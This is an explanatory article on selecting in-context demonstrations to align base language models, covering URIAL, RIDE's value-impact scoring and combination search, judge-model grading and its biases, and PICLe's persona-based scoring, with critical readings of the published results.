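# Choosing in-context demonstrations by alignment score

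## What does it mean to align a model with examples in its prompt?

In-context alignment steers a language model (a program that continues text, a word or piece of a word at a time) towards the kind of answer people prefer by putting a few worked examples in its prompt. These examples, called demonstrations, are usually questions with good answers, and the model's answer to the next question tends to resemble those answers. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. Different demonstrations lead to different answers, so the choice matters. At first people chose by hand. In later work, researchers try candidates on a batch of questions, grade the answers, and keep the candidates with the best alignment score, a number that measures how well the answers match the intended preference.

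A very short prompt with two demonstrations might read:

> Question: How long should I boil an egg? Answer: About ten minutes for a firm yolk. Cool it under the tap afterwards. Question: How do I get candle wax off a table? Answer: Harden it with ice and lift it with a plastic card. Try a hidden spot first. Question: How do I stop a door squeaking? Answer:

The prompt ends after the last "Answer:", and the model continues from there. Both answers above give a fix in one sentence and a tip in a second, so the model is likely to write a third answer in the same form, even though the prompt contains no instruction to be brief or to include a tip.

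Giving a model demonstrations in its prompt is called in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) set out the standard description and introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. A zero-shot prompt contains no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a few-shot prompt contains as many as fit, which for GPT-3 meant roughly 10 to 100. On the quiz dataset TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with none, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few. A recent textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), still uses these terms. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one that it met in training. Demonstrations used for alignment may likewise only select a way of answering that the model already had.

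### Base models and tuned models

A base model has only been trained to predict text, much of it from the web. A tuned model, such as a chat assistant, has been trained further. Its developers usually train it on instructions paired with good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and often then use people's comparisons between answers to push it towards the preferred ones (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF).

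A base model often does badly when a user just asks it something. A plausible reason, given by Han (2023) in *In-Context Alignment*, is that a web page may list a question among related questions without answering any of them, so a good predictor of web text may respond to a question with more questions. The model can still have the knowledge needed to answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, compared the base model LLaMA-13B with Vicuna-13B, which they had tuned from it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, LLaMA scored 47.0 and Vicuna 52.1. On open-ended questions graded on a ten-point scale, LLaMA scored 2.61 and Vicuna 6.39.

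That gap made base models the obvious first test of alignment by prompt. Nobody has trained them to match preferences, so if one starts to behave like an assistant, the prompt is the cause. A tuned model answers politely even with an empty prompt, so it would be hard to tell what the demonstrations had added.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attempt at the AI company Anthropic. The team gave models with up to 52 billion weights a prompt of 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in total. Two team members wrote the conversations ad hoc, before the team had built any evaluations. The prompt improved the models' scores on some 200 comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It also reduced the toxic text they produced, with larger reductions in larger models when the input was toxic. None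 of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, which fits the idea that a prompt brings out a whole manner of answering. The team still expected prompting to have serious limits, because it may only get a model to imitate some blend of its training text.

Han used a larger pool, of 9,716 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, and for each new question retrieved the most similar ones, about nine on average (per-input selection). GPT-4 judged the responses. With no demonstrations, base Llama-2-13B beat an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, on 11.4% of test prompts. With retrieved demonstrations, the base model won on 78.4%, close to the 84.1% for the tuned version, Llama-2-13B-chat. With demonstrations drawn at random from the pool, the base model won on 62.9%, so about three quarters of the gain from retrieved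 demonstrations came from having any decent demonstrations at all, and the rest came from choosing them by similarity.

### URIAL

The best-known prompt of this kind uses the same three demonstrations for every question. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, called it URIAL, short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment". It has two parts and runs to 1,011 tokens (the word-pieces that models read and write):

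- A system prompt, meaning a general description of the assistant's role, which asks for helpful, well-structured, honest and safe answers.
- Three hand-written demonstrations. In one, a user asks how best to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer declines, sympathises and suggests lawful alternatives. The others concern a detective who wants a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and common types of renewable energy.

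"Restyled" refers to the answers. A plain answer to the energy question would be a bare list of sources. The URIAL version opens with a greeting, gives a numbered list with a topic and details for each item, and closes with a summary and an invitation to ask more. Lin and colleagues noticed that people often disliked base models' plainer answers even when the facts were right, and they modelled the URIAL style on ChatGPT and GPT-4.

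They tested it on 1,000 instructions, using three base models from 2023 and tuned versions of each. The scores below are averages over six aspects of quality, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Base model | No demonstrations | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

GPT-4 scored about 4.80 on the same test. With Llama-2-7b, a fixed set of plain demonstrations scored only 3.18. Retrieving relevant demonstrations for each question from 800,000 candidates raised the score to 3.72, still below the score with URIAL's three well-styled demonstrations. URIAL also added the system prompt, so the gain may not have come from the demonstrations alone, but *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) varied the format, the system prompt and the examples, and found that the examples mattered most.

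It is safer to conclude from the table that URIAL is as good as tuning than that it is better. Human annotators compared 100 pairs of answers and called 71% of them ties for Mistral-7b and 75% for Llama-2-70b, though URIAL won about twice as many of the rest as it lost. The test also used mostly single questions. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, later found that URIAL did worse than the tuned versions of most models on a benchmark with follow-up questions.

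Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning for alignment is mostly "superficial", meaning that a model gets its knowledge from pre-training and tuning mainly teaches it a style for talking to users. This hypothesis goes back to the LIMA project of 2023, which tuned a good assistant on only 1,000 examples. To support it, Lin and colleagues cited URIAL's scores and also checked how the base model would have ranked each token in a tuned Llama-2's answers, given the same preceding text. The tuned model's choice was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Where the two models' choices differed, the tokens were mostly openers, connectives and safety disclaimers.

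The measurement is informative, but it makes the base model look more like the tuned model than it is, because at every position the base model continues text that the tuned model has written. A refusal and a compliant answer can differ from the first word, and once a refusal has begun, a base model will readily predict the rest. Those few tokens can matter a lot. In Lin and colleagues' own results, Llama-2-7b with no demonstrations scored 1.57 for safety, while its tuned version scored 5.00. They also did not propose URIAL as a general replacement for tuning, and named coding, mathematics and interactive agents as areas where tuning may still be necessary.

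They also tried a different set of three demonstrations on Mistral-7b. The average score moved from 4.63 to 4.64, and they took this to show that URIAL is robust to the choice of demonstrations. This is weak evidence, since it rests on one alternative set and one model.

### Who grades the answers, and on what

All these scores need a grader, because open-ended questions have no answer key. Human graders are slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use one of two kinds of model.

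A judge model is a language model that grades answers against written criteria. In the two basic set-ups that Zheng and colleagues describe, the judge either picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer. It can also work from a reference answer, which helps in mathematics. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. However, when GPT-4 compared two similar answers in both orders, it gave consistent verdicts only 65.0% of the time, and judges can also favour padded answers. The method is still standard in 2026, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists robustness among the method's open problems.

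A reward model learns its criteria from pairs of answers. Its developers train it to give the better answer in each pair a higher score, as Askell and colleagues describe. After training, it needs no rubric, and *JudgeBench* (2024) notes that reward models score each response independently. This makes them convenient for ranking thousands of answers. The advantage of a judge is that a researcher can change the target preference by rewriting a paragraph of instructions.

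Three benchmarks recur in this field, each with a judge model as grader.

| Benchmark | Size | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| just-eval-instruct | 1,000 instructions, 200 of them for safety | 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions in eight categories | up to 10 for each turn |
| AlpacaEval | 805 instructions | win rate against a baseline model, 0% to 100% |

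Lin and colleagues built the first of these for URIAL, and it overlaps with the others, taking 42% of its instructions from AlpacaEval and 8% from MT-Bench. GPT-4 grades responses to 800 of the instructions on every aspect except safety, and ChatGPT grades responses to the other 200 on safety.

AlpacaEval's uncorrected win rate favors long answers, so anyone who uses it to choose demonstrations may just be choosing the ones that produce long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked one GPT-4 model to be concise and then to be detailed, and its win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. They also built a corrected version that estimates the win rate if both answers were equally long, and with it the same change raised the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark is still used, for instance in *SP^2DPO* (2026). Some researchers use only its instructions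 and grade the answers from 1 to 5, so an "AlpacaEval" score of 4.5 and one of 45% are different measurements.

### The selection problem

With a grader in hand, choosing demonstrations becomes an optimisation problem. Let $C$ be the pool of candidate demonstrations, $M$ the model, and $v(q, a)$ the scoring function, which gives answer $a$ to question $q$ its alignment score. Write $M(S, q)$ for the model's answer when the prompt holds the demonstrations $S$ followed by $q$. If users' questions come from a distribution $D$, the best set of $k$ demonstrations is

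$$S^* = \arg\max_{S \subseteq C,\; |S| = k} \; \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D}\big[\, v(q, M(S, q)) \,\big].$$

Nobody can compute that expectation, because nobody has all the questions. In practice a researcher collects a scoring set $Q$ and maximises the average over it:

$$\hat{S} = \arg\max_{S \subseteq C,\; |S| = k} \; \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} v(q, M(S, q)).$$

*Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) states essentially the second version for tasks with known correct answers, where $v$ checks the model's output against a label. Alignment has no such label, so a judge or reward model scores the output instead, and its faults become part of the objective.

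The set $\hat{S}$ is the best one for $Q$, but not necessarily for $D$. Checking this requires a held-out set of questions that played no part in the choice. Wan and colleagues searched on 20% of each task's data and tested on the other 80%. The formula also treats $S$ as an unordered set, but the order of demonstrations in a prompt can change the answers.

Solving the problem exactly takes a lot of computation. A pool of only 40 candidates contains 9,880 different sets of three. Scoring each set on 100 questions means generating and grading 988,000 answers, even without testing different orderings of each set.

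### From hand-picking to measurement

One reason to take the trouble, even though three hand-written demonstrations did so well, is that a good result from a hand-made prompt doesn't show why the prompt works. Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, criticize URIAL for offering no quantitative analysis of why its demonstrations work or what each feature of their style contributes. Without that analysis, someone who wants to align a model to a different preference, or who has a different model, must choose demonstrations mostly by taste.

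Choosing examples by taste is also unreliable. *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data* (2023) points out that models can be sensitive to the content, order and length of a prompt, and that different tasks may need different examples. Space was also limited at the time. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens, which left little room for unhelpful demonstrations. Context windows are now much larger, so space is mostly no longer a reason to choose demonstrations carefully, but sensitivity to the prompt is a separate reason.

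Demonstrations are also used with tuned models, even though a user can just tell these models what to do. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2023) treats demonstrations as an optional part of an instruction, placed after the task description. Wan and colleagues found that they still help. On a suite of hard reasoning and language tasks, a plain "Let's think step by step" with well-chosen demonstrations beat elaborately optimised instructions with random ones. The study mainly used PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, all since superseded, and measured accuracy, so the result applies to preferences only by analogy.

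In a case closer to preferences, Zheng and colleagues added three sample judgments to the prompt of their GPT-4 judge. This raised how often it gave the same verdict when the two answers were swapped from 65.0% to 77.5%. They still kept the prompt without demonstrations as their default, because the longer one cost four times as much and might have introduced new biases.

Many of the strongest models are closed, but a customer who cannot retrain one can still write its prompt. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, count this among the main attractions of methods that do not change the weights. Tuning also aims at one broad notion of a good answer, while a hospital, a children's publisher and a debating club might each want something narrower. A few demonstrations are an easy way to ask for it.

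## How is a demonstration scored by the answers it produces?

The fullest example of scoring demonstrations by the answers they produce is RIDE (Restyled In-context-learning Demonstration Exemplars), which Hua and colleagues published in February 2025. They score candidates one at a time, have a language model rewrite the best ones in a few set styles, and then search for a good combination of three.

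### Value impact

Hua and colleagues call their score value impact. For one candidate demonstration, it takes these steps:

1. A base model answers a query with no demonstration in the prompt.
2. The same model answers the same query with the candidate in front of it.
3. A judge model, GPT-4o, grades both answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, factuality, depth, engagement, clarity and safety.
4. On each criterion, subtract the grade without the demonstration from the grade with it.
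5. Average the differences over 50 queries from just-eval-instruct.

Let $M(\varnothing, q)$ be the model's answer to $q$ with no demonstration and $M(\{c\}, q)$ its answer with the candidate $c$. The value impact of $c$ on criterion $v$, over the scoring set $Q$, is

$$\bar{\delta}_v(c) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \Big[\, v\big(q, M(\{c\}, q)\big) - v\big(q, M(\varnothing, q)\big) \Big].$$

Suppose the candidate is a question about making coffee in a French press, answered in numbered steps, and the scoring set has three queries. The grades below are invented.

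| Query | Helpfulness without → with | Difference | Engagement without → with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I repot a cactus? | 2 → 4 | +2 | 3 → 3 | 0 |
| Why is the sky blue? | 3 → 4 | +1 | 3 → 2 | −1 |
| What should I name my kitten? | 4 → 3 | −1 | 4 → 3 | −1 |

The value impact on helpfulness is (2 + 1 − 1) / 3 = +0.67, and on engagement it is (0 − 1 − 1) / 3 = −0.67. The other four criteria work the same way, and the mean of all six gives a single number for ranking.

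Subtracting the grades without a demonstration makes the score easy to read, since a negative value means the demonstration did harm. Those grades are the same for every candidate, so ranking by value impact gives the same order as ranking by the average grade with the demonstration. The model has to produce the answers without a demonstration only once.

The candidates came from UltraChat, a large collection of chat dialogues, and SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. The table shows the real value impacts of the candidates that did best on at least one criterion, with the best figures in bold.

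| Demonstration | Helpful | Factual | Deep | Engaging | Clear | Safe | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee in a French press, in numbered steps | **+0.52** | +0.79 | +0.59 | −0.70 | **+0.85** | +0.01 | +0.34 |
| Opting out of a website's cookies | +0.06 | **+1.11** | −0.17 | −1.18 | +0.37 | +0.59 | +0.13 |
| Letter asking a landlord to mend a window | −0.04 | +0.37 | **+0.60** | −0.83 | −0.67 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
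| List of bands similar to a given one | +0.49 | +0.81 | −0.25 | **+0.48** | +0.79 | −0.14 | +0.36 |
| Refusal to write insults about a classmate | +0.47 | +1.02 | +0.29 | +0.04 | +0.76 | **+1.95** | +0.76 |

The landlord letter improved depth more than any other candidate but made the answers slightly worse overall. The refusal has the highest mean of the five, even excluding safety (0.52, against 0.46 for the list of bands).

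The scores in the safety column probably come from far fewer than 50 queries. A fifth of the questions in just-eval-instruct test safety, so a sample of 50 would contain about ten of them. Without demonstrations, the base model's average safety score seems to be about 2.2, which is much too low if the judge was also grading answers to harmless questions for safety.

Hua and colleagues picked out four features of style in these winners: long answers, a conversational tone, a three-part structure (introduction, numbered points, summary), and refusals that go on to give useful advice. Five examples are weak evidence for these conclusions, because demonstrations such as a letter to a landlord and a coffee recipe differ in more than length. The researchers next ran a better test, in which they changed the style of a single demonstration.

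### Rewriting the high scorers

They took the 20 candidates with the highest value impact from each dataset and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers. The prompt contained an instruction, an example answer in the target style (a guide to deep-frying a turkey, for instance), and the question and answer to rewrite. They then measured the value impact of each new version on its own. Each figure is an average over 20 demonstrations.

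| Style of the answer | UltraChat: mean of six criteria | SORRY-Bench: mean of six criteria | SORRY-Bench: safety only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.18 | 0.74 | 1.93 |
| Three-part | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Longer | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Conversational | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| All three combined | 1.02 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Refusal with advice | – | 0.80 | 2.19 |

For the UltraChat demonstrations, which Hua and colleagues call factuality examples, rewriting in the combined style multiplied the average value impact by more than five. None of the unrewritten UltraChat winners in the earlier table comes near 1.02, so rewriting did more than choosing a better original could have. For the safety demonstrations, every style except refusal removed most of the effect on safety.

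The refusal style added little to the originals (1.93 to 2.19), perhaps because some of them were already in that style. SORRY-Bench contains only questions, so a language model had to write the original answers. Hua and colleagues present the same text of the refusal about the classmate both as a top-scoring candidate and as a rewrite in the refusal style.

The published rewrites change some content as well as style, although the paper describes the rewriting as an intervention on style alone. The coffee answer gains a water temperature of 200°F. An answer about the taste of durian goes from one short paragraph to five numbered points, with new tasting notes including almond, vanilla and caramel. Some of the gain may therefore come from showing the model richer answers, and some may come from GPT-4o, as the judge, preferring the kind of text it had written.

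### Searching for a combination

The value impact score and the search both come from an earlier paper on a different problem, *Assistive Large Language Model Agents for Socially-Aware Negotiation Dialogues* (Hua, Qu and Haffari, 2024). In that paper, two models haggled as buyer and seller while a third rewrote the seller's rude remarks. A demonstration for the rewriting model scored well if the whole negotiation then ended better. The score weighted the final price at 0.7, and reaching a deal, gaining trust and improving the business relationship at 0.1 each.

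The search starts from the candidates with the best individual scores and swaps them out one at a time. With a starting set of A, B and C, it works like this:

- Replace A with D, the next candidate on the ranked list, and measure the value impact of the new set {D, B, C} on the scoring queries. Then try E in place of A, and so on down the list.
- If several replacements in a row lower the score, stop trying to replace A. This is the early pruning. In the negotiation study, Hua and colleagues stopped after two.
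- Do the same for B and C, then repeat the procedure from the new sets, and at the end keep the best set found.

The pruning relies on that study's observation that a demonstration with a high score on its own tends to raise the score of a set that includes it. If so, candidates far down the list are rarely worth trying. However, the search can miss a demonstration that helps little on its own but supplies what the others lack.

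RIDE's pool contained the UltraChat demonstrations in the combined style and the safety demonstrations in both the combined and refusal styles, or 60 candidates if every version counts. Hua and colleagues fixed the set size at three to match URIAL. The search can't be repeated from their description alone, because they don't give the pruning limit and they describe a starting set of 20, which doesn't fit a final set of three.

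They ended up with three sets:

- The factual set has three UltraChat demonstrations in the combined style: the French press, the environmental effects of mining in Central and South America, and the taste of durian. Its value impact, averaged over the six criteria, was 1.32.
- The uniform set replaces durian with the request for insults about a classmate, and its answer is in the combined style too. Its value impact was 1.45.
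- The hybrid set is the same as the uniform set except that the classmate answer is in the refusal style. Its value impact was 1.53.

### Benchmark results

Hua and colleagues compared these sets with URIAL on three 7-billion-parameter base models from 2023 and 2024, and tested no newer models. According to the paper, the just-eval-instruct results exclude the 50 queries used for scoring. The AlpacaEval column gives an average on a 1-to-5 scale, excluding safety, and the MT-Bench column gives scores out of 10.

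| Base model | Demonstrations | just-eval-instruct | Of which safety | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | URIAL | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.99 | 4.70 |
| | Factual | 3.95 | 2.81 | 4.08 | 4.93 |
| | Uniform | 4.07 | 4.17 | 4.00 | 4.67 |
| | Hybrid | 4.16 | 4.45 | 3.98 | 4.74 |
| Mistral-7B | URIAL | 4.50 | 4.89 | 4.34 | 6.46 |
| | Factual | 4.55 | 4.13 | 4.56 | 6.74 |
| | Uniform | 4.55 | 4.50 | 4.52 | 6.43 |
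| | Hybrid | 4.60 | 4.89 | 4.47 | 6.52 |
| OLMo-7B | URIAL | 3.51 | 2.70 | 3.56 | 3.53 |
| | Factual | 3.41 | 1.79 | 3.62 | 3.85 |
| | Uniform | 3.47 | 2.44 | 3.61 | 3.38 |
| | Hybrid | 3.48 | 2.69 | 3.60 | 3.61 |

On just-eval-instruct, the hybrid set and URIAL's three handwritten demonstrations score almost the same. The hybrid set is ahead by 0.01 on Llama-2 and 0.10 on Mistral, and behind by 0.03 on OLMo. OLMo's context window is only 2,048 tokens, so Hua and colleagues had to cut points from their demonstrations, which may have lowered the hybrid set's score. On Mistral, where the hybrid set's lead is largest, its answers were also 18% longer than URIAL's (253 words against 215).

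The factual set does best on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench for all three models. Its safety score is much lower, at 2.81 on Llama-2 against URIAL's 4.42, because it has no demonstration of a refusal. The headline gains over URIAL therefore come from different sets on different benchmarks, but a user has to pick one set. The paper's abstract also swaps the benchmarks for two of these gains. The rise from 4.50 to 4.60 is on just-eval-instruct, and the rise from 4.34 to 4.56 is on AlpacaEval. The claim that RIDE beats URIAL in every setting on MT-Bench holds for the factual and hybrid sets, but the uniform set does slightly worse than URIAL on all three models.

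Hua and colleagues also compared Mistral-7B, prompted with their demonstrations, to Mistral-7B-Instruct, the tuned version of the same model. The base model was well ahead on just-eval-instruct (4.60 with the hybrid set against 4.03) and AlpacaEval (4.56 with the factual set against 4.09). On MT-Bench the tuned model scored 6.59, and the base model beat that only with the factual set.

In one small test of correctness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked responses to MT-Bench questions with a definite answer as right or wrong. The factual set beat URIAL by 27.5% to 20% on Llama-2, 42.5% to 32.5% on Mistral and 35% to 30% on OLMo. All the percentages for a single turn are multiples of five, which suggests about 20 questions per turn, so the leads are only a few answers. Still, the factual set led on all three models, and marking correctness leaves less room for a judge's taste in style than grading engagement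 does.

### Did ranking the candidates help?

All the sets above went through ranking, rewriting and a search, so we can't tell from their scores how much each step contributed. To test the ranking, Hua and colleagues replaced the top-20 candidates with 20 random ones, applied the same rewriting and search, and repeated the test five times. The hybrid sets built from random candidates had an average value impact of 1.43, against 1.53 with ranked candidates. The gap was about the same for the factual set (1.21 against 1.32) and the uniform set (1.35 against 1.45). Hua and colleagues conclude that ranking is "essential".

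That seems too strong, because random candidates gave more than nine tenths of the gain. About three quarters of the remaining gap for the hybrid set is in depth and clarity, and most of the rest is in helpfulness. The safety scores are nearly equal (2.23 and 2.24), so almost any refusal in the right style would apparently have worked as well. The paper also doesn't report the spread of the five random runs, so the best of them may have matched the ranked set.

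The 0.10 was measured on the same 50 validation queries that Hua and colleagues used to rank the candidates, and the appendix on this comparison does not report value impact on held-out queries. A candidate that scored well on those queries by chance would also score well in this comparison.

The published numbers make this harder to interpret because the benchmark scores and value impacts probably come from the same answers. The benchmark scores should come from the test queries and the value impacts from the validation queries. Subtracting a set's value impact from its benchmark score should then give roughly the base model's score without demonstrations, with some scatter because the queries differ. But for Llama-2-7B, the result for helpfulness is 2.05 with the factual, uniform and hybrid sets, and the three sets also agree to the second decimal on the other five criteria (2.54, 2.86,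 2.70, 3.40 and 2.21). Two separate samples of questions would almost never agree this closely.

If those were answers to the test queries, the comparison with random candidates was held-out after all, and the random hybrid sets would have averaged about 4.05 on the benchmark, a little below URIAL's 4.15. If they were answers to the validation queries, the Llama-2 benchmark scores are not held-out. This check isn't possible for the other two models.

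*Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) reports a cleaner version of this experiment in robotics. Its demonstrations are recordings of a robot doing a task, scored by how useful they are to the robot. On held-out episodes, the robot succeeded 77.5% of the time with the highest-scoring recordings, 67.5% with random ones and 54.6% with the lowest-scoring ones. This is good evidence that scoring demonstrations by results can improve performance on new cases. It is not conclusive for alignment, where success is measured by a judge's opinion rather than by whether a robot completes its task.

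### Do individual scores add up?

Hua and colleagues argue that a search is needed because the top individual scorers don't necessarily make the best set. They combined the two best factuality candidates with the best safety candidate, and on Llama-2-7B this set scored 3.31 on just-eval-instruct, against 4.16 for the hybrid set. They credit the difference to the search.

The simple set may have lacked the rewriting as well as the search. Hua and colleagues define it using the candidate lists before rewriting, and they don't say in the appendix that discusses the result whether they rewrote it. Rewriting could explain the gap of 0.85, since it raised the score of the average factuality demonstration by 0.84. However, retrieving similar demonstrations from a pool defined as rewritten scored only 3.38, which is some evidence against that explanation. A test of the rewritten top three without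 search is still needed to tell whether rewriting explains the gap.

The claim is probably right, and other figures in the paper support it better. Two average factuality demonstrations in the combined style and one average refusal have individual value impacts of 1.02, 1.02 and 0.80, which sum to 2.84. The base model starts at about 2.63 on a scale that ends at 5, so no set could gain more than 2.37. The hybrid set gained 1.53, and much of the improvement from one good demonstration would also have come from another.

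An unrewritten safety demonstration, alone in the prompt, raised the safety score by 1.93 on average. The simple set contained the best safety candidate but scored only 2.55 for safety, about 0.34 above the base model. The two factuality demonstrations in that set seem to have cancelled most of its effect. The lack of rewriting can't explain the small gain, because the demonstrations that averaged 1.93 were also unrewritten. Safety demonstrations in the combined style raised safety by only 0.31 on their own, but the uniform set, which included one of them, raised it by 1.96. The search may have found an unusual demonstration, since its answer still opens with a plain refusal.

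Work on tasks with known answers supports the same conclusion. In *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, Purohit, V and colleagues (2025) found that increasing the number of hand-picked demonstrations from five to seven lowered accuracy on the GSM8K arithmetic problems from 73.5% to 68.8%. They warn that demonstrations chosen independently can interfere with each other or teach the same skill twice. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) interprets earlier work on coverage as evidence that a set's usefulness depends on its composition as well as the quality of each example.

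Many selection methods therefore score demonstrations together. A greedy search, like the one Zhao and colleagues ran on MT-Bench, adds one demonstration at a time to those already chosen. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes a beam search, which keeps the four most promising partial combinations at each step and extends each one. A small trained model estimates how useful each combination is, with more weight on the demonstrations closest to the question.

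### The cost of scoring by generation

Scoring a set takes as many answers as scoring a single demonstration, but there are far more sets than single demonstrations. With 50 queries, scoring each prompt takes 50 answers and at least 50 judge calls, or 300 calls if the judge grades the six criteria separately. Hua and colleagues do not say how many candidates they scored, so the 1,000 candidates and 200 sets below are illustrations.

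| What to score | Prompts | Answers to generate and grade |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration (the baseline) | 1 | 50 |
| 1,000 single candidates | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Rewritten versions of the top 40 | 180 | 9,000 |
| A pruned search over 200 sets | 200 | 10,000 |
| Every set of three from 60 candidates | 34,220 | 1,711,000 |

Trying every order as well would multiply the last row by six. A random control like the one in RIDE adds five more rounds of rewriting and searching.

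Researchers usually take fewer measurements. In the negotiation study, where every score required a simulated conversation, Hua and colleagues tried only a random subset of the candidates on a few dialogues and simulated one ending for each. Each score then takes less computation but is noisier.

CASE, a method from Purohit and colleagues, reduces the number of model runs by using them where they can change the decision. It treats the choice among sets of five demonstrations as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which each set is like a slot machine with an unknown payout. CASE keeps a list of the ten sets that currently look best and five challengers. At each step it runs the model on one set, chosen to reduce the uncertainty about which sets belong in the top ten, and then updates its estimates for all of them. On TabMWP, a dataset of word problems with tables, CASE used 1,420 model calls,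 compared with 9,986 for EXPLORA, an earlier method from the same group. On GSM8K, it used 480, compared with 3,619. Accuracy was about the same or slightly better.

CASE estimates a set's score as a weighted sum of contributions from its members, but the RIDE figures are evidence against that assumption. The method can tolerate this because it uses the sum only to decide what to try next, and the model's actual answers correct the estimates. Purohit and colleagues tested it on reasoning questions, where checking an answer takes almost no work. For alignment, each call to the model would also require a call to a judge.

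In *Easier to Judge than to Find*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) replace most of the runs with predictions. They run the model on training questions with random demonstrations, record which combinations led to a correct answer, and train small classifiers to predict success for a new question and a proposed set. At test time, the method draws random sets until a classifier accepts one, and only then runs the language model. On five text-classification datasets, with Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B, it was up to 23 times faster than other selection methods and had the best average accuracy. The classifiers still learn from answers the language model generates, but those runs happen during training, and one batch can serve many later questions.

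## Can a demonstration be scored without trying it on many inputs?

Value impact, the score behind RIDE, requires generating and grading about 50 new answers for every candidate demonstration. Several methods avoid most of that work by scoring something easier to obtain: the probability a model assigns to the demonstration's text, a judge model's rating of its answer, or how predictable it makes the next question. These methods score the demonstration itself or a sign of its usefulness, whereas value impact measures its effect on the answers that follow. That effect may be small even when the demonstration's own answer is excellent.

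### PICLe

*PICLe* (Persona In-Context Learning; Choi and Li, 2024) aims to move a model towards a chosen persona, meaning a trait, belief or aim such as agreeableness, an interest in literature or a desire for power. The model reads a statement and answers whether it would say it. The right answer is yes if the statement fits the persona and no if it doesn't. PICLe chooses three demonstrations, each a statement with its yes or no answer.

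The method treats a language model as a mixture of many personas. If $x$ is the prompt, $a$ the answer and $\phi$ a persona, then

$$p(a \mid x) = \int p(a \mid x, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid x)\, d\phi.$$

The term $p(\phi \mid x)$ is the weight that the persona $\phi$ receives once the prompt contains $x$. To get answers in the style of the target persona, we want text that makes this weight as large as possible. Bayes' rule gives

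$$p(\phi \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \phi)\, p(\phi)}{p(x)}.$$

The prior $p(\phi)$ is the same whichever statement we put in the prompt, so it can't affect the ranking. Taking logarithms of the rest gives the score:

$$\delta(x) = \log p(x \mid \phi) - \log p(x).$$

A statement scores well if the persona would be likely to produce it and the ordinary model would not.

The second term is easy to compute. We run the original model on the statement and add up the log-probabilities it assigns to the statement's tokens. The first term requires a model that already has the persona, so Choi and Li fine-tune a copy of the original on the pool of candidate statements, which takes less than a minute on one graphics card. They use the copy only for scoring, and the original model, with its weights unchanged, answers the test questions.

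Here is an example for the persona "interest in literature", with invented numbers:

| Statement | Tokens | Log-probability, persona copy | Log-probability, original | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books are important to me. | 6 | −11.4 | −15.0 | 3.6 |
| I would rather read a novel than watch the film of it. | 13 | −31.8 | −37.0 | 5.2 |
| I enjoy arguing about what a poem means and why its author wrote it. | 15 | −39.0 | −48.0 | 9.0 |

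The statement about poems scores higher because it is about 8,100 times as probable under the persona copy as under the original ($e^{9.0}$), while the first statement is about 37 times as probable. A method that picked the most probable statement under either model would have chosen the first.

The example also shows a bias towards length. The first and third statements both gain 0.6 per token, but the third scores higher because it has more tokens and $\delta$ is a sum over tokens. Choi and Li observe that PICLe tends to choose long, descriptive statements and take this as a sign that these statements express the persona better. That may be true, but the tendency also comes partly from the summing. A score based on probability alone has the opposite bias, because every extra token lowers it.

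PICLe scores each statement separately and takes the top three, so it cannot account for repetition among them. For narcissism, two of its three choices begin "I am great" and then claim superiority over other people. The second probably adds less than its score indicates.

### What PICLe's results show

The test used 99 personas from an Anthropic dataset, each with 500 statements that fit the persona and 500 that don't. For each persona, Choi and Li used 700 statements for fine-tuning and selection and kept 300 for testing. The figures below are the percentages of correct answers on the test statements, averaged over the personas. Llama-2 refers to the tuned 7-billion-parameter chat model.

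| How the three demonstrations were chosen | Llama-2 | Vicuna-7B | GPT-J-6B | Llama-2, fitting statements only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 65.5 | 50.1 | – | 65.5 |
| At random | 79.7 | 72.8 | 58.4 | 91.5 |
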